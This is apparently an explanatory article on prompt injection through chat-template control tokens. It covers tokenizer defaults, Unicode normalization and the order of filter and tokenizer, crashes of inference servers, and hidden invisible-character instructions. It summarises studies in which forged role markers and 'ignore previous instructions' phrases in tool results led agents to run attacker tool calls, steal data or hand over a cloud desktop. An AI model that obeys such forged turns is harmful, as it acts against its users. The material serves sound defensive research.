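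For chat models, Karpathy thought that developers could also use apply_chat_template, the Hugging Face function that renders a conversation. Willison called it a better option and expected it to handle control strings correctly, but added, "I'd like to see confirmation of that". However, the 2026 audit found that on 99.6% of the tokenizers (all but one), this function also turned a control string in a user message into a control token.

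The function fails because it renders the whole conversation as a string before tokenizing it. If the flag is turned on at that point, it applies to the entire string and also splits the template's own markers, so the model receives the real role boundaries as ordinary text. To use the flag safely, a developer has to encode the messages separately from the template. Even then, the tool or reasoning markers would still get through on more than half of the audited tokenizers.

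Few developers appear to use the flag. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues put the share of open-source models that turn it on at roughly zero. They added that inference frameworks, the programs that run models on a server, would not start with it on.

Karpathy's most drastic proposal, and the one that has held up best, was that libraries should remove the feature that lets encoding functions create control tokens by searching text for them. Only separate code that the developer writes for the purpose would add control tokens. If libraries worked this way, it would not matter which tokens a model's developer had declared special.

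### What the libraries do with control strings

Tokenizer libraries differ in how they treat a control string in ordinary text, and the differences are partly a matter of defaults.

tiktoken, OpenAI's library, refuses by default. Its main encoding function raises an error if the text contains a control string, because such strings could trick a model into unintended behavior. A developer can list strings that the function may convert, or use a second function, encode_ordinary, which treats everything as plain text. Karpathy recommended always using the second one. The default error protects an application only if it encodes messages separately, however. A program that has already joined the markers and messages into one string must allow the markers, and the function will then convert the attacker's copies as well.

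Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's first tokenizer encoded the markers around a user's instruction as ordinary text, together with the user's words, so a user could type the same markers and break the template. Mistral fixed this in later versions by replacing the markers with control tokens that exist only as numbers. The software encodes each message separately and puts these numbers between the results. The markers printed in the documentation are only there for human readers. The change also saved tokens, since each old marker could take three.

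Mistral AI says that users can't inject these tokens because no string corresponds to them. That is true of Mistral's own encoding method, but a developer who downloads a Mistral model doesn't automatically get this protection. When Yang and colleagues tested Ministral 3 8B with standard tokenization, markers typed into a message became control tokens.

The popular inference server vLLM has handled control tokens in message text differently depending on the model. Programmers should never use the plain text encoder for chats, according to a comment in vLLM's documented code for Mistral's tokenizer. vLLM instead sends the list of messages to mistral-common, Mistral's own tokenizer library. For other models, Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM 0.11.0 by placing six chat and tool markers in user messages and tool results, and all six reached the model as reserved identifiers.

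llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has gone further than most in keeping track of who wrote each part of a prompt. It previously used a template engine called Minja, whose documentation listed the "glaring" injection risks of chat templates among the problems it did not aim to solve. With the replacement engine, llama.cpp offers a feature called input marking, which attaches a label to text from users and keeps the label while the template runs. Instead of one string, the template produces a list of pieces, each labelled as user input or not, and the server can decide for each piece whether to look for control tokens.

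The label has to survive the template's changes to the text. Capitalizing a message preserves it, and simple concatenation keeps the pieces separate. But if a template uses a function that merges several strings into one, the result is labeled as user input only if every part was. A message merged with the template's own text would therefore lose its label, and a control string inside it could become a control token again. A stricter rule would label the result as user input if any part was.

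Labelling also has side effects. Some templates build a role marker by placing punctuation around the role name supplied with the message. Labelling treats that name as user input, so the marker no longer works as a control token. Other templates add a space before each message so that the tokenizer can join the space to the first word. Labelling separates the template's space from the message, so the space becomes its own token and the model receives a slightly different sequence.

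Developers have to turn on input marking, and elsewhere llama.cpp's defaults favor converting control strings to control tokens. Its server has a `/tokenize` endpoint that returns the tokens for a piece of text. In July, *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint* (IsaacDynamo, 2025) let callers treat control strings as plain text, but conversion remained the default. Developers who use this endpoint to prepare message text need to know about the option.

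### Hosted services

Whoever deploys an open-weight model chooses the tokenizer settings and is responsible for the result. A hosted service chooses them for its customers, who usually send a list of messages. The provider can encode each message as plain text, reject control strings or delete them. Zhan and colleagues limited their findings to models that developers run themselves, leaving out services that reject control strings in user text. The audit's 100% figure likewise applies to downloadable tokenizers, not to commercial chat services.

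Outsiders can rarely tell which method a provider uses, because they see text, not token identifiers. In 2024, Karpathy noticed that ChatGPT could not repeat the string for the end-of-text marker. The service might have been deleting the string, or the string might have been reaching the model in a form it processed incorrectly. Only the second possibility would be a security concern.

Rejecting control strings is safe but inconvenient for people who have legitimate reasons to write them. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the support forum of Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching and writing code, krzysztop asked how to work on a project that taught programmers about language models. The service refused to process the project's files because they contained control strings as examples. The reply was that this was a deliberate protection against prompt injection and that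 users could not change it. The thread also contains a suggestion to replace the strings with safe words, as web pages escape characters that have a meaning in HTML. Encoding the strings as plain text would let the user keep the files unchanged without any reserved identifier reaching the model.

Hosted services can also be at risk, because many run open-weight models with inference software that anyone can download. Ding and colleagues reported that control strings in ordinary messages caused failures on Microsoft Azure, Google Vertex AI, Nvidia NIM, OpenRouter and SiliconFlow, among others.

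### Crashes

Those failures were a second kind of harm, in which the control token disrupts the server instead of causing the model to misidentify who is speaking. An inference server often handles requests from hundreds of users at once, so one message that stops it can interrupt them all.

Ding and colleagues found the problem in several components. In vLLM, the code that works out where images and videos belong in a prompt treated certain control tokens as proof that the user had attached a file, and it failed if there was no file. In Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, similar input corrupted the server's record of current requests and later crashed the process that controlled the graphics processor. Ollama, a program for running models locally, tried to read memory outside its permitted area.

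The researchers reported these flaws in July and August 2025. At the time of the talk, they listed vLLM, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as having fixed them. SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's inference server had not responded. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, replied that the behavior was not a vulnerability, and Meta thought it let users disrupt only their own service. The team also built an automated tool to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations. It found none, but the researchers tested only from the outside and thought the question needed more study.

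vLLM's fix took longer than the talk suggested. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an advisory published in May 2026, the flaw affected every version from 0.6.1 up to the release of 0.20.0, which fixed it. OSV gives it a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates it high. The advisory attributes the crash to text that vLLM had "interpreted as control", but classifies the flaw as CWE-129, a failure to check a position in a list before using it. Adding that check stops the crash. It does not by itself stop the tokenizer from converting text into control tokens, so an administrator who has installed the update still needs to test how the server encodes messages and tool results.

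## Unicode normalization and tokenizer mismatches

An application can try to stop forged boundaries by searching each message for control strings before tokenizing it. This works only if the tokenizer looks for markers in the same text that the filter searched. In the IIS, Spotify and HostSplit failures, a step changed the text after a check had approved it. Several steps in a model pipeline can also change a message after the filter has searched it.

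### The four normalization forms

Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. The letter é can be a single character, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, a mark that attaches to the letter before it. Both look the same on screen, but their bytes differ, so a program that compares bytes won't match them. Unicode normalization removes such differences by converting text to a standard form.

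The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four forms, based on two kinds of equivalence. The two versions of é are canonically equivalent, meaning they are the same character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share a basic meaning but may look different, such as the superscript ² and the digit 2.

| Form | Equivalence | Recombines parts? | é becomes | The ligature ﬁ becomes |
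|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | no | e + accent | ﬁ (unchanged) |
| NFC | canonical | yes | é | ﬁ (unchanged) |
| NFKD | compatibility | no | e + accent | f + i |
| NFKC | compatibility | yes | é | f + i |

All four forms start by splitting characters into their parts and sorting the combining marks into a fixed order. NFC and NFKC then recombine the parts where possible. This step does not restore compatibility characters, so NFKC never turns f and i back into a ligature.

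Many compatibility characters are variants of ordinary letters and punctuation for special layouts. East Asian typography, for example, has full-width characters, which are as wide as a Chinese character, and rotated braces for vertical text. NFKD and NFKC turn these into plain ASCII letters and braces, while NFC and NFD leave them alone. A message with no ASCII punctuation can therefore contain some after NFKD or NFKC normalization. Computer formats, including many role markers, use this punctuation to show structure.

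None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes text that is entirely ASCII, so normalizing a message does not remove a control string typed in ASCII.

The Unicode Consortium warns that the compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase distinctions that can matter. NFKC, for example, turns 2⁵ into 25. The Consortium's FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as usernames, especially where security is a concern. Chat messages are general text, and a model that has to do arithmetic needs input that distinguishes exponents from other digits.

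### What tokenizers do to the text

Most tokenizers for recent models apply little or no normalization. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compared 14 widely used tokenizers. Ten apply none of the four Unicode normalization forms, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The tokenizers of Qwen3 and Aya use NFC, and TokenMonster uses NFD. Only the tokenizer of XGLM, an older multilingual model, uses NFKC.

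A developer who trains a new tokenizer may get NFKC without choosing it. SentencePiece, a popular library for building tokenizers, applies a variant of NFKC with some extra handling of spaces by default, though developers can turn normalization off by selecting the "identity" rule. Three of the 14 tokenizers in the comparison split text in SentencePiece's style, and two of them, Phi-3's and Gemma 2's, don't normalize it.

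A filter that applies standard NFKC can normalize text differently from a SentencePiece tokenizer. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the library does not implement NFKC in full, and developers can supply their own table of replacements, including ones that delete characters. Deleting a character from the middle of a string can create a word that was not there before, as happened with Git's protected folder on Macs. SentencePiece stores the chosen normalization rule in the model file and has a command that applies it to any text, so a defender can see exactly what text the tokenizer will process.

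### Filter, normalizer, matcher

Whether normalization can defeat a filter depends on the order of three steps: the filter's search for control strings, normalization, and the tokenizer's search for markers. Let *x* be the message and *N*(*x*) its normalized form.

| Order | Text the filter searches | Text the tokenizer searches for markers | Can normalization create a marker the filter missed? |
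|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, tokenizer's search, normalizer | *x* | *x* | No |
| Filter, normalizer, tokenizer's search | *x* | *N*(*x*) | Yes |
| Normalizer, filter, tokenizer's search | *N*(*x*) | *N*(*x*) | No |

In the first order, the normalizer can still produce text that looks like a marker, but the tokenizer has already finished searching for markers, so it encodes the text as ordinary tokens rather than a reserved identifier. The second order repeats the mistake in HostSplit. The third follows the rule of canonicalizing before checking, and stays safe as long as no later step changes the text again.

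Hugging Face tokenizers have a setting called "normalized" for each added token, which determines whether the tokenizer looks for that token in the normalized text or in the original. In Hugging Face's example, a developer adds the token "yesterday" to a tokenizer that converts text to lower case. With the setting on, the tokenizer also finds the token in "I saw a lion Yesterday", despite the capital letter.

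The "normalized" setting is off by default for tokens added as special and on for all others, which often include tool and reasoning markers. If the developer keeps this default, the tokenizer will accept more spellings of these markers than of those added as special.

Developers can override the default, and evidently have in several major model families. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes a system that speeds up tokenization but accepts only tokenizers that find every added token before normalizing. Zhang and Cao ran it with the tokenizers of Qwen3, gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so normalization inside those four tokenizers can't turn an unusual spelling into a marker.

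An application can still cause this problem, whatever the tokenizer's settings, if it filters a web page, then applies NFKC to make the text easier to search, and passes the result to the model. A filter that neutralizes control strings by rewriting them in full-width characters would be especially vulnerable, because NFKC would convert those characters back to ASCII.

Joining two normalized strings can produce text that is not normalized, because an accent at the start of the second string can combine with the last letter of the first. A program that needs the joined text in normalized form has to check again around the join.

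### The 16,415 altered control strings

Yang and colleagues tested tokenizers on 16,415 variations of control strings, which they generated by changing capitalization, inserting spaces and invisible zero-width characters, substituting full-width characters, and applying the four Unicode normalization forms. Without a defense, 27.3% of the variations produced a reserved identifier. With the special-token flag on, 5.1% still did. The flag misses most of Qwen3.8-27B's control tokens, and the rate for that model with the flag on was 18.3%.

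In the same test, filters that search for a list of known control strings stopped every successful variation. Such a filter changes a message only if it contains a listed string, so the successful variations must still have contained a marker in a spelling that the filter knew. The 27.3% figure is therefore not the success rate of disguised markers. Many of the alterations would leave a marker intact, such as applying NFC to a string that is already ASCII, or adding a space next to a marker instead of inside it.

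The test found no case in which a tokenizer turned a spelling the filter didn't recognize into a control token. One of the filters replaced control strings with full-width versions, and no tokenizer converted these back into markers. That fits the evidence that most current tokenizers either don't use NFKC or search for markers before normalizing. A tokenizer with SentencePiece's default normalization and the "normalized" setting on could give a different result, so developers need to run the test on the tokenizer they deploy. The published figures don't show which kinds of alteration succeeded most often.

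### A filter with a different tokenizer

Some safety filters are themselves language models, trained to classify messages as safe or harmful. Such a filter has its own tokenizer, which may not match that of the model it protects, so the two models can get different information from the same characters.

The tokenizers in *TokSuite* differ widely in how much of the original text they preserve. The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model from 2018, removes zero-width characters or converts them to standard ones, reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and replaces anything outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" token. Llama 3.2's tokenizer keeps all of these characters. A filter built on mBERT's tokenizer and placed in front of Llama 3.2 would classify a simplified copy of the message that Llama 3.2 receives.

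To measure the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that were identical except for their tokenizers. They tested them on about 5,000 questions with changes that occur in real text, such as missing accents or a Cyrillic letter in place of a similar-looking Latin one. The changes affected some models more than others, but all of them performed poorly on decorative Unicode formatting such as letters in circles. A filter and a model with different tokenizers can therefore respond differently to the same unusual text, even if they were trained on the same data.

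*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) concludes from earlier research that attackers can often get past filters and learned classifiers by changing their wording or hiding instructions in other text.

Giving the filter and the model the same tokenizer removes most of these differences, but two implementations of one tokenizer can still disagree. Zhang and Cao compared Gigatoken, a fast tokenizer library, with Hugging Face's on 3.8 billion web documents, using 11 tokenizers. The results differed in 558 of 41.8 billion cases. Zhang and Cao examined 554 of these and traced each one to a rare character that Gigatoken handled according to a newer version of Unicode. When they gave Gigatoken the same Unicode data as Hugging Face's library, all 41.8 billion results matched.

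An error that affects about one document in 75 million hardly matters for ordinary text. It matters more in security, because an attacker can choose the rare character that triggers it, as in the Spotify case.

### Transcripts that go through the tokenizer again

An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the server every time it needs a reply. The server can reuse the model's earlier computation for the unchanged part, but the tokenizer normally starts again from the first character. Zhang and Cao examined 153,951 calls by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found that the median call added about 1,500 characters to a context of roughly 100,000 tokens. A tool result from early in a session can therefore pass through the tokenizer many times, and a mistake in any pass can change how the model interprets it.

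Storing the conversation as text between turns loses security information, because a real marker and a harmless mention of it decode to the same characters. If *E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder, then *D*(*E*(*t*)) = *t* normally holds for a text *t*, but *E*(*D*(*s*)) may differ from *s* when *s* is a list of token identifiers.

Suppose a server safely encodes a tool result when it arrives, so that a control string in it becomes six ordinary tokens. The server then saves the conversation as a single string. If it encodes that string with default settings on the next turn, the control string becomes one reserved identifier, without the attacker sending anything new. The same can happen with the model's own answers, for example if the model quotes a control string from a page and spells it out in ordinary tokens.

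Yang and colleagues' defense protects only text that passes through their template code, and they exclude systems that rebuild prompts in this way from its guarantee. A server can avoid the problem by storing each message separately with its role and encoding it as message content on every turn. It can also keep the token identifiers from the previous turn, provided it joins them to the new ones correctly.

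Joining new text to already tokenized text is difficult because the new text can change the earlier tokens. If one request ends in "pipe" and the next adds "line", the tokenizer has to encode "pipeline", which may be a single token. New text can also combine with a preceding letter under normalization, or complete a control string that began earlier. A filter that examines only the new text would miss that control string.

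The fastokens library reuses earlier tokens without checking the boundary where the old text meets the new text. In Zhang and Cao's tests, it returned wrong token identifiers for 78 of 279 replayed requests. Their own system re-encodes the end of the old text together with the new text, keeping old tokens only up to a point that the new text can't affect. If it finds no such point nearby, it re-encodes more of the old text. It also requires the stored text to match the start of the new request exactly, because some chat templates rewrite earlier turns.

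These precautions ensure that the system returns the same identifiers as the standard tokenizer, but they don't make those identifiers safe. If the standard tokenizer converts control strings in message text into control tokens, the system does too.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

Some tokens contain only part of a multi-byte UTF-8 character. For example, the symbol ∀ takes three bytes, and a tokenizer may put the first two in one token and the third in another, so neither token is valid UTF-8 by itself.

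*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can generate ill-formed UTF-8, meaning bytes that don't represent valid text, if its vocabulary has any tokens that contain only part of a character. This is because the model can produce any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including one that ends partway through a character.

This applies to nearly all well-known model families. Byte-level tokenizers, which OpenAI, Qwen and Llama 3 use, build their vocabularies from bytes without regard to where characters begin and end. Byte-fallback tokenizers, such as those of Gemma 3 and the first Mistral models, keep characters whole where they can and use 256 single-byte tokens for the rest, but many of those bytes are not valid UTF-8 on their own.

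The paper also proves that decoding tokens in batches and joining the results can give different text from decoding them all at once. If a batch ends in the middle of a character, each half is invalid, and joining the decoded halves doesn't restore the character. Programs that show an answer as the model generates it have to decode in batches, and several were written as if this were harmless. Users of Hugging Face's inference server reported garbled characters in 2023, and vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang later needed similar fixes.

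SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, crashed in a test that asked for a single emoji, failing all 100 examples. It was checking whole characters, but the model was producing pieces of them. After its developers changed it to work with bytes, it stopped crashing and got 62 of the 100 right.

A program that encounters invalid bytes can stop, delete them, or substitute the replacement character, �. Most tokenizers substitute �. The Unicode standard, as quoted by Firestone and colleagues, strongly discourages silent deletion because joining the text on either side may make it "take a new meaning". PostgreSQL's developers had the same worry when they decided how many bytes to replace.

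Deleting invalid bytes from a stored transcript could join two harmless fragments into a control string, which the tokenizer would convert to a control token on the next turn. Substituting the replacement character avoids this by keeping the fragments apart. Firestone and colleagues demonstrated garbled text and crashes but not forged boundaries, so this is a risk to test for rather than a documented attack.

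### Hidden text is a separate problem

Invisible Unicode characters can carry an instruction that a reviewer would not notice, but the instruction stays in the message where it arrived and has that message's role. A typed control string is visible in the raw text, but it changes how the model divides the conversation. Invisible characters would forge a boundary only if a later step converted them into a visible control string and sent it through the tokenizer again.

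*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow hidden instructions. The test used 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a different answer hidden in invisible characters. Graves encoded each letter of the hidden instruction as either eight invisible characters or one. Some prompts gave no hint, some told the model which invisible characters to look for, and others explained the whole code. In one group of prompts with the full explanation, Graves worded the hidden instruction as an attack, with a phrase about ignoring previous instructions. Including ordinary questions as a control, the test had 270 cases.

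Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the test several times, with and without a tool for running Python code, and produced 8,308 answers. An answer counted as following the hidden instruction if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The rates across all the hidden-text cases were:

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
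| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. But these averages include cases where the system prompt contained a hint, which an attacker who controls only a web page or an email could not normally add. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations of model and code reached 98–100%.

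The encoding also affected how often the models followed hidden instructions. With hints and the tool, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction hidden with one character per letter, but only 48–68% of those that used eight. GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of the instructions that used eight characters per letter, but almost none of those that used one. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data may be responsible, but did not inspect the tokenizers.

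The high rates are weak evidence that models confuse one role with another. The hidden text did not imitate a role marker in any of these cases. In the cases with hints, the model was told in the system prompt that the text contained a hidden instruction, so it could reasonably have concluded that the developer wanted the instruction decoded. The attack wording also had mixed effects. Across both tool settings, it lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4 from 32.0% to 23.9% but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4 from 43.7% to 59.6%.

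Hidden text and forged boundaries therefore need different checks. A defender can find hidden text by inspecting the characters in a message, but can't delete all the invisible ones, because some Indian scripts and many emoji depend on them. Finding a forged boundary made with a real control token requires inspecting the token identifiers. An agent that can run code needs both checks, because it may decode a hidden message itself and receive the result as new text. Schwarz recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again.

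## Identifier or appearance: which one the model obeys

Encoding message text as ordinary tokens removes a forged marker's reserved identifier but leaves its spelling, which the model may still treat as a boundary. How much this defense helps depends on how much of the attack's success comes from the identifier rather than the spelling.

### ChatInject changed both at once

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much a forged template adds to an ordinary injection. They hid an attacker's instruction in a tool result, after a stock phrase about ignoring all previous instructions. They tested the same words as plain text and placed inside the target model's own role markers, which made the stock phrase seem to come from the system and the instruction from the user.

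Across six open-weight models, plain-text attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, and adding the markers raised this to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the markers raised the average from 15.13% to 45.90%. On AgentDojo, the rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The markers also interfered with the users' own tasks. Qwen3-235B completed 50.9% of these when the injection was plain text and 28.3% when it had markers.

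This comparison can't show why the markers worked. Adding them changed the text, and also changed the identifiers if the tokenizer converted the markers into control tokens. Chang and colleagues couldn't check whether that happened, because they used the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards text to hosting companies.

Their other tests gave conflicting evidence. When they rewrote the markers in visually similar Unicode characters, success against Qwen3-235B fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as plain text. This might mean that the identifier matters, but the change also removed the familiar spelling, because the tokenizer receives different characters. Another test altered a random tenth of the template's characters, which would stop many markers from matching a control token. The attack still worked better than plain text on all three models tested. Markers from gpt-oss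 also raised success against Qwen3-235B to 36.0%, even though they belong to another model's format. Both results suggest that a rough resemblance is sometimes enough.

### The same characters, encoded two ways

Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of token identifiers from that of appearance by keeping the text fixed and changing only the identifiers. They used cases from InjecAgent and put the same kind of forged block in each tool result, one that appears to end the result and open a system turn containing the attacker's instruction. They sent token identifiers directly to the inference server, so they knew exactly what each model received.

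They compared four versions of every case:

| Condition | Forged markers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved identifiers | as the default tokenizer produces it |
| Split | same text, as ordinary subwords | 7 to 33 tokens longer |
| Matched | same text, with reserved identifiers | same as Split |
| Plaintext | role labels in plain words, such as "System:" | varies |

The Matched condition is there because splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, which could affect the model by itself. Matched keeps the reserved identifiers and adds the same number of tokens elsewhere, by cutting ordinary words at the start of the tool result into unusual pieces. Matched and Split therefore have the same text and length, and differ in whether the markers have their reserved identifiers. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) between them is the identity gap:

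identity gap = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

For GLM-4.5 on direct-harm attacks, for example, it is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 percentage points.

The main experiment had eight configurations, each combining a model with one of InjecAgent's two attack types. For each configuration, the researchers ran the same 400 cases under every condition so that they could compare results case by case. They repeated each configuration three to five times because up to 23.7% of individual outcomes changed between identical runs. They accepted a difference between conditions as real only if it was statistically significant in every run.

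| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
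| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

Matched was always within 1.7 points of Reserved, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. Removing the identifiers produced gaps of 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. On Llama and Seed-OSS, an attacker whose markers arrived as ordinary text did worse than one who used no markers.

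Zhan and colleagues also tested whether splitting text at the boundary, rather than losing the identifier, had disrupted the attack. They moved Matched's extra tokens to the ordinary words just before or just after a marker. Llama's gap shrank when the extra tokens came after the marker but stayed above 40 points, and the other large gaps hardly changed.

On AgentDojo the gaps were smaller in absolute terms, partly because the attacks succeeded less often to begin with. Across 409 pairs of user task and attacker goal, the gap was 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. The relative drops could still be large. On a separate set of travel tasks, removing the identifiers cut the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 30.2% to 4.7%, a drop of five-sixths. On banking tasks with Llama, the rate fell from 19.1% to 6.7%, a drop of about two-thirds.

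### Qwen3-8B recognizes the text by reasoning

Qwen3-8B is the exception on InjecAgent. Direct-harm attacks on it succeeded 75.3% of the time with split markers and 20.4% with plain text, so the template's appearance raised success by about 55 points and the identifier by only 8. Slightly misspelling the split markers lowered success by 39 points on this model, but changed it by less than 10 points in either direction on the others.

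Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the success rate with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved identifiers rose slightly. The identity gap between the two grew from 8 points to 50. On data theft, where there had been no clear gap, it grew to 26 points.

Zhan and colleagues argue that a reserved identifier directly marks the start of a new turn, while a split marker requires the model to infer it from the text. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B often failed to make this inference and made no tool call. Reasoning therefore made the model more vulnerable to imitation markers. Turning reasoning off in Qwen3-32B roughly doubled the gap between the two kinds of marker, from 18 points to 35. On GLM-4.5 the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points, because split markers rarely worked on that model even with reasoning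 on.

The 8-point figure also depends on the wording of the forgery. Zhan and colleagues tried two other forged blocks on Qwen3-8B. With one, about 94% of attacks succeeded in every condition, so there was no gap. With the other, the gap was 19 points.

### Why an earlier test found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had reached a different conclusion about Qwen3-8B. Their paper mainly describes an automated attack that uses forged templates. They tried it on 942 commercial agents at a large technology company and found 70 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run commands, waste computing resources or steal private data. One agent can have several vulnerabilities, so the count doesn't give the share of agents at risk. In one case, on Alibaba Cloud's Agentbay, the attack gave full control of a user's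 cloud desktop. Two popular open-source agent frameworks, OpenHands and AutoGen, also passed web content containing forged templates to the model without cleaning it.

To find out why forged templates work, Deng and colleagues altered the markers and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would make the attacker's tool call. They used only cases in which the forged template had succeeded and a plain injection had failed. Splitting each marker into single characters lowered the probability from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like punctuation rather than particular control tokens.

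When Zhan and colleagues split markers into single characters in their own Qwen3-8B cases, the attack success rate fell by 54 points. They then repeated Deng and colleagues' measurement on 209 cases selected in the same way and reproduced the earlier result, with the average probability falling only from 99.998% to 99.860%.

The two measurements conflict because a probability this close to 100% barely changes even when the odds change a lot. A probability of 99.998% means odds of about 50,000 to 1, while 99.860% means about 700 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, which started lower, the same measurement fell from 95.52% to 55.72%. Zhan and colleagues also supply the beginning of a tool call in their version of the measurement, so it shows which tool the model would choose but not whether it would have called one.

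Deng and colleagues' data suggest that splitting the markers had an effect. The model's attention to the injected text, a measure of how strongly the model draws on that text, fell from 10.82 to 6.22 after the split, although the probability barely changed.

### The learned vector behind the identifier

To test whether the learned vector that an identifier selects explains the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in its place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. They ran this on 510 direct-harm cases:

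| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| another control token's | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| the most similar ordinary token's | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| the average of the marker's subwords | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| none replaced, marker split into subwords | 78.2% | 39.8% |

The vector of another control token, one that doesn't normally open or close a turn, worked about as well as the right one, so the models were not responding to one exact marker. On Llama, an ordinary token's vector also restored the whole attack, so the token doesn't have to be reserved. The results for Qwen3-8B are less informative because its attacks lost only 6 points when the markers were split.

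An attacker who can only send text can't replace vectors but can type ordinary tokens, and Zhan and colleagues recovered most of the attack's effect by searching for substitutes among them. The identity gap therefore measures how much of its effect the standard forgery loses without its identifiers, and an attacker who adapts may lose much less.

The preference for reserved markers seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this training, using 200 cases. A model that has not had it doesn't know when to stop, so its complete replies are hard to score. The researchers instead supplied the start of a tool call and compared the model's raw scores, called logits, for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. They then calculated how much the reserved identifiers shifted the comparison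 toward the attacker:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A difference in logits is the natural logarithm of a change in odds. After tuning, the identifiers roughly doubled the odds of the attacker's tool on Qwen3-8B (*e*^0.68 ≈ 2) and multiplied them by about 2,500 on Qwen3-1.7B. Before tuning, the identifiers made no real difference on one model and worked against the attacker on the other two. This fits the idea that models learn to treat the markers as real boundaries because the markers appear only there in training chats.

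### A forged turn in a user message

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that appearance mattered far more than the identifier. They gave five models 296 short tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text or answering a question about a passage. The user message contained the text to process, followed by an attacker's instruction to reply with a particular code. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the code.

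One version contained only the instruction. In the others, the instruction followed a forged boundary that made it look as if the user's message had ended, the assistant had answered briefly, and a new user message had begun. The researchers encoded the boundary either as ordinary text or with its reserved identifiers.

| Model | No forged boundary | Boundary as ordinary text | Boundary with identifiers |
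|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% |

The averages divide the attack's gain into two parts:

appearance: 92.8 − 62.4 = 30.4 points

identifier: 99.9 − 92.8 = 7.1 points

Appearance thus accounts for 81% of the total 37.5-point gain. A misspelled imitation of the markers did as well as the correct spelling, at 93.0%.

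However, the attack already succeeded 92.8% of the time on average without the identifiers, so they could add at most 7.2 points, and they added 7.1. The same limit hid the effect in Deng and colleagues' test. Ministral was the only model with much room for the success rate to rise, and there the identifiers added 32.8 points. The gains on all five models sum to 35.8 points, so Ministral accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average gain.

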